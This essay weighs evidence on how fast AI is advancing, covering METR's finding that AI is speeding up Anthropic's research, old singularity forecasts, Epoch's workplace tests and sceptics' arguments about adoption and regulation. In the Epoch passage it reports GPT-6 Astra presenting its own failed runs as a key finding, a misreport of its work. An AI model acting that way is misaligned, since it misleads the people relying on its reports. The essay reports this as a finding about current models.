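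The complaint that AI was making little progress was fair when people made it, but they were wrong to expect the slow pace to last. The evaluation group METR times how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is slightly more than tripling each year, and closer to every three or four months since 2024, which is growth of 8 to 16 times a year. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

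Good forecasters also underestimated AI's progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of successful prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. Events given a 2.3% chance should still happen about once in 43 times, so one miss proves little, but the same superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on other tests as well. Believers did better, though by less than they sometimes suggest. In a late 2021 discussion of the olympiad, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Paul Christiano put it at 8%.

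Williams also credits Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for a 2021 sketch of AI up to 2026 that has held up surprisingly well. That is impressive, but people are more likely to reread old scenarios that came true than ones that didn't.

Critics who expected Moore's law to falter were roughly right. Kurzweil had predicted that by about 2020, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁶ operations a second. A $699 graphics card released that year performed about 30 trillion, so $1,000 bought roughly 1/230 of what he had predicted.

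The end of Moore's law hardly slowed AI, because companies bought far more chips and designed them specially for neural networks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Even fourfold annual growth adds up to about a millionfold increase in ten years, compared with a 32-fold increase from doubling every two years. The end of Moore's law could still matter later, since no company can multiply its spending this fast for long.

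Sceptics also appealed to expert opinion. None of the 80 leading AI researchers who replied to Oren Etzioni's survey of March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years. Their forecast was correct, but it did not support Etzioni's conclusion that there was no urgency, and many experts have since decided that there is. It is still unclear whether people should have started working on alignment earlier. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Either too few people worked on the problem in time, or early work on it does not help much.

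### The proponents' own dates

| Forecast | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (1999): transformative nanotechnology | No later than 2010 | Has not arrived |
| Yudkowsky (about 2001): his institute's AI surpasses people | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | The institute built no such AI |
| Kurzweil (2005): a supercomputer matches his estimate of the brain's capacity | 2010 | One did in 2011 |
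| Kurzweil (2005): robots in the bloodstream greatly extend life | 2020s | None in use |
| Kurzweil (2005): a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | One passed a short version in 2025 |
| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Undecided |

Whether a machine passes the Turing test depends on the rules. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. Kurzweil's 2002 bet on the question requires two-hour interviews. In his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he kept 2045 as his date for the singularity and 2029 as his date for human-level AI, a forecast that looked reckless in 2005 but now looks ordinary.

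Kurzweil's medical forecasts have done much worse. In 2005 Kurzweil, who was 57, credited the many pills he took each day with keeping his biological age at 40 for 15 years. Quiggin remarked that year that he looked to be in his early fifties in the jacket photograph. American life expectancy rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79 in 2024, but nanorobots contributed nothing to the gain. Quiggin also warned that believers could claim success in nanotechnology by relabelling ordinary chips, whose parts were already small enough to qualify.

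Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate where progress depended on computing and least accurate where it required slow experiments on molecules or patients. Sceptics now emphasise this difference.

Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he has disowned much of what he wrote then. But the forecast resembles his current one. In both, a new technology arrives suddenly and by default kills everyone. This is a good reason to discount his near certainty about extinction, but a weaker reason to ignore his arguments, because someone can be among the first to notice a danger and still misjudge when it will arrive or how likely it is.

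### Does each advance get harder?

Steven Novella, Allen and Greaves, and François Chollet argued that progress gets harder as it goes on, but none of them could measure whether the difficulty was growing faster than the capacity to do research. In 2026 METR tried to measure this inside Anthropic.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing and staffing. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did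 between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the prospect of rapid self-improvement very seriously, had expected AI to speed things up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

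The estimate has serious weaknesses. Other reasonable choices of benchmarks and methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

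Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project and did not see the redacted material, thinks the finding implies an even larger change in the work of individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Models improve because companies use more computing and because they find better algorithms. If half of past progress came from each, and computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If two-thirds came from algorithms, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.
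2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important, output rises only with the square root of labour. A threefold gain from labour alone therefore needs nine times as much of it, and a twofold gain needs four times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times the old level.

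Cotra stresses that the figure of ten is very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. Such reports are poor evidence. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved, and newer data described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that they now speed programmers up. In a July note, METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the amount of code written at Anthropic. Under a standard economic model, that rise implies a 2.8-fold gain if coding had been half of a researcher's work and the new code was as good as the old. This is far below ten, though it covers only the effect of coding agents.

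Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion. But that depends on the next change of pace, which nobody has measured. At 1.9 times the old speed, a step that used to take 24 months takes a little under 13. If each later step is shorter than the last by the same proportion, the whole series, including the first 24 months, ends within about four and a quarter years, much as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. If the pace instead stays at 1.9 times its old level, progress is faster but there is no explosion. METR has measured one change in one company over one year. This is real evidence that Good's process has begun, but it does not settle Hanson's question of whether it will run away.

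Some scientists deny that the singularity has even begun. On July 25, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered that AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. Altman was certainly exaggerating, but Good's hypothesis requires only machines that help to design better machines, and METR found them doing this. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic had told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly crossed an early warning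 threshold.

### Right about the direction, doubtful about the speed

Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He separates three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He accepts the direction of all three but doubts the predicted speed and scale. Unlike many earlier critics, he does not dismiss current systems as fancy autocomplete, predict that progress is about to stall, or think that human abilities depend on something machines can't reproduce.

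His most general reason for doubt is that "Crazy things rarely happen". The believers predict the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, so they need extraordinary evidence. This is a good starting point, but surprising results should change the estimate. Suppose that in 2022 you gave fast progress a 5% chance. Suppose also that AI had a 16% chance of winning gold at the mathematics olympiad if progress was fast, which was Yudkowsky's forecast, and a 2.3% chance if it was slow, which was the superforecasters' forecast. The gold medal should then raise your estimate to 27%, and a second, independent surprise of the same size would raise it to 72%. However, AI's successes are not independent, and a mathematics medal is better evidence for the first of Williams's claims than for the third.

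Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against the third claim in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged buildings, production lines and jobs around them, about forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from turning it into useful products and from getting people and organisations to change how they work. This last step is slow, and safety requirements make it slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. The two expect people to keep control through much of the process, and much of human work to shift towards supervising AI.

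This explains Kurzweil's record fairly well. It is also compatible with impressive results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and no institution has to change how it works. The best reply is that AI research is an exception too. An AI company can give its own staff a new model as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or regulators. Even if hospitals and factories take decades to adopt AI, Good's process could run inside a few companies in the meantime, and METR's finding suggests that it may have started. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that even a very capable system needs experiments, equipment and people's cooperation before it can change much outside those companies. That argument is stronger against predictions of instant abundance than against the fear that such a system might escape control.

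Epoch AI's tests support the sceptics on a different point. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff at the small research organisation gave models tasks from their own jobs and marked the output as they would a colleague's. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, while Epoch could hand over a task only if a model met 100%. Slow adoption can't explain these results, because Epoch wants to use AI and has no regulator stopping it.

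The mistakes were often errors of judgment. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so severely that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's graphics. The models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable could usually do it acceptably in one try.

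Three weeks later, Epoch published a second round with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts.

METR and Epoch can both be right, because METR estimated how fast models are improving, mainly on tasks with clear answers, while Epoch measured how far they still are from replacing an employee on tasks without clear answers. But Epoch's result makes Cotra's tenfold gain harder to believe. Readers of Crooked Timber raised Amdahl's law against Kurzweil in 2005. It implies that researchers can work ten times as fast only if everything they still do themselves, including checking and correcting the machine, takes no more than a tenth of the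 time the whole job used to take. Models that treat their own errors as discoveries need a lot of checking. However, Anthropic's staff have stronger models than the ones Epoch could test, and they may save most of their time on the clearly defined parts of their work.

The gap on real work is also closing. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects, in fields from architecture to animation, that an AI can complete well enough for a paying client. When the index was released, the best agent completed 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, about double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8, but still failed on about five projects out of six.

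Williams concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, so sceptics must accept that the believers might be right. He also thinks the direction of change alone is hugely important. Some believers expect a century of technological progress in a decade. At half that speed it would take twenty years, which is still faster than any government has had to cope with.

### Who will pay?

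John Quiggin, the economist who called the singularity science fiction in 2005, reposted his old review in October 2026 under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The joke is that fusion has always been about that far off. The comparison would have been fair in 2014, when Bostrom noted that the expected date for human-level AI was receding by about a year every year. More recently the expected date has moved closer, by 13 years between Katja Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers.

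By November 29, Quiggin was less dismissive. If superintelligent agents become real, he wrote, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise it will transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. In that case, most of the money companies have put into data centres will be lost and the building boom will stop. He found the second outcome a bit more plausible, citing a chart that showed spending on AI use levelling off, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

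This forecast is about revenue, and a company can build a powerful system while losing its investors' money. But a crash would probably slow AI down, because training runs have grown with investors' money and Cotra's model treats labour and computing for experiments as equally important. METR's finding that computing did not explain the latest acceleration suggests that progress would not stop at once.

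Quiggin's doubts have not made him an opponent of regulation. In *The red flag (not that one)*, published the same day, Quiggin (2026) answered the investor Marc Andreessen, who had compared resistance to AI with the Victorian law that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of motor vehicles. Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878, before the first petrol car, and abolished speed limits in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. A 30 mph limit in built-up areas took effect in 1935, and road deaths fell by more than a tenth in its first year. Britain now has fewer than 2,000 a year.

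The example works well against Andreessen, but as a guide to AI it has the same limit as Brown and Duguid's nuclear example in 2000. Britain learned to regulate cars from the deaths they caused. That method suits fraud or biased software, but it doesn't help with an accident so large that nobody gets to learn from it.

### Whose apocalypse?

Other sceptics focus less on what machines can do than on who gains from the discussion. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls warnings from Altman and Musk "politics masked as predictions". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that executives who talk about a hypothetical catastrophe can pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, which helps them get capital, light regulation and power over decisions. He says this talk also draws attention away from people such as warehouse workers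 whose movements an algorithm dictates. He complains that President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but put its firmest obligations on the developers of the largest models.

Those two complaints are hard to reconcile, because the developers of the largest models are the executives he says are escaping regulation. The charge that they invented the danger is also harder to defend when METR, which took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, finds that AI is speeding up AI research. But the way METR had to publish supports part of O'Sullivan's argument, because the best evidence on such an important question belongs to a company that was preparing to sell shares, and the company decided how much of it the public could see.

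In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026), the British writer Martin Robbins objects that hardly anyone outside the elite is interested in an AI apocalypse. He compares the peers and MPs who asked the prime minister to ban superintelligence with the archbishop who told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end, while ordinary people dealt with whichever warlord had just arrived. He notes that AI has not featured in the answers when Ipsos asks Britons to name the country's main issues without a prompt. This is a fair warning to politicians who think they have a popular movement behind them, but the public's lack of interest has no bearing on what AI can do.

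His objections to the bill are better. He writes that it would ban a technology that does not exist, is not being developed in Britain and has no workable definition. The second point is doubtful, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and has long aimed to build general intelligence, but the third is serious. The bill also covers any resource that might reasonably be expected to assist the work, which Robbins thinks could include the graphics card in a games console. Its maximum penalty is life in prison.

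Legislators could replace the vague word with something measurable, as California's SB 1047 did by counting the operations used in training. But that count is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and direct tests are becoming less reliable just as lawmakers begin to need them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research are also getting harder to measure.
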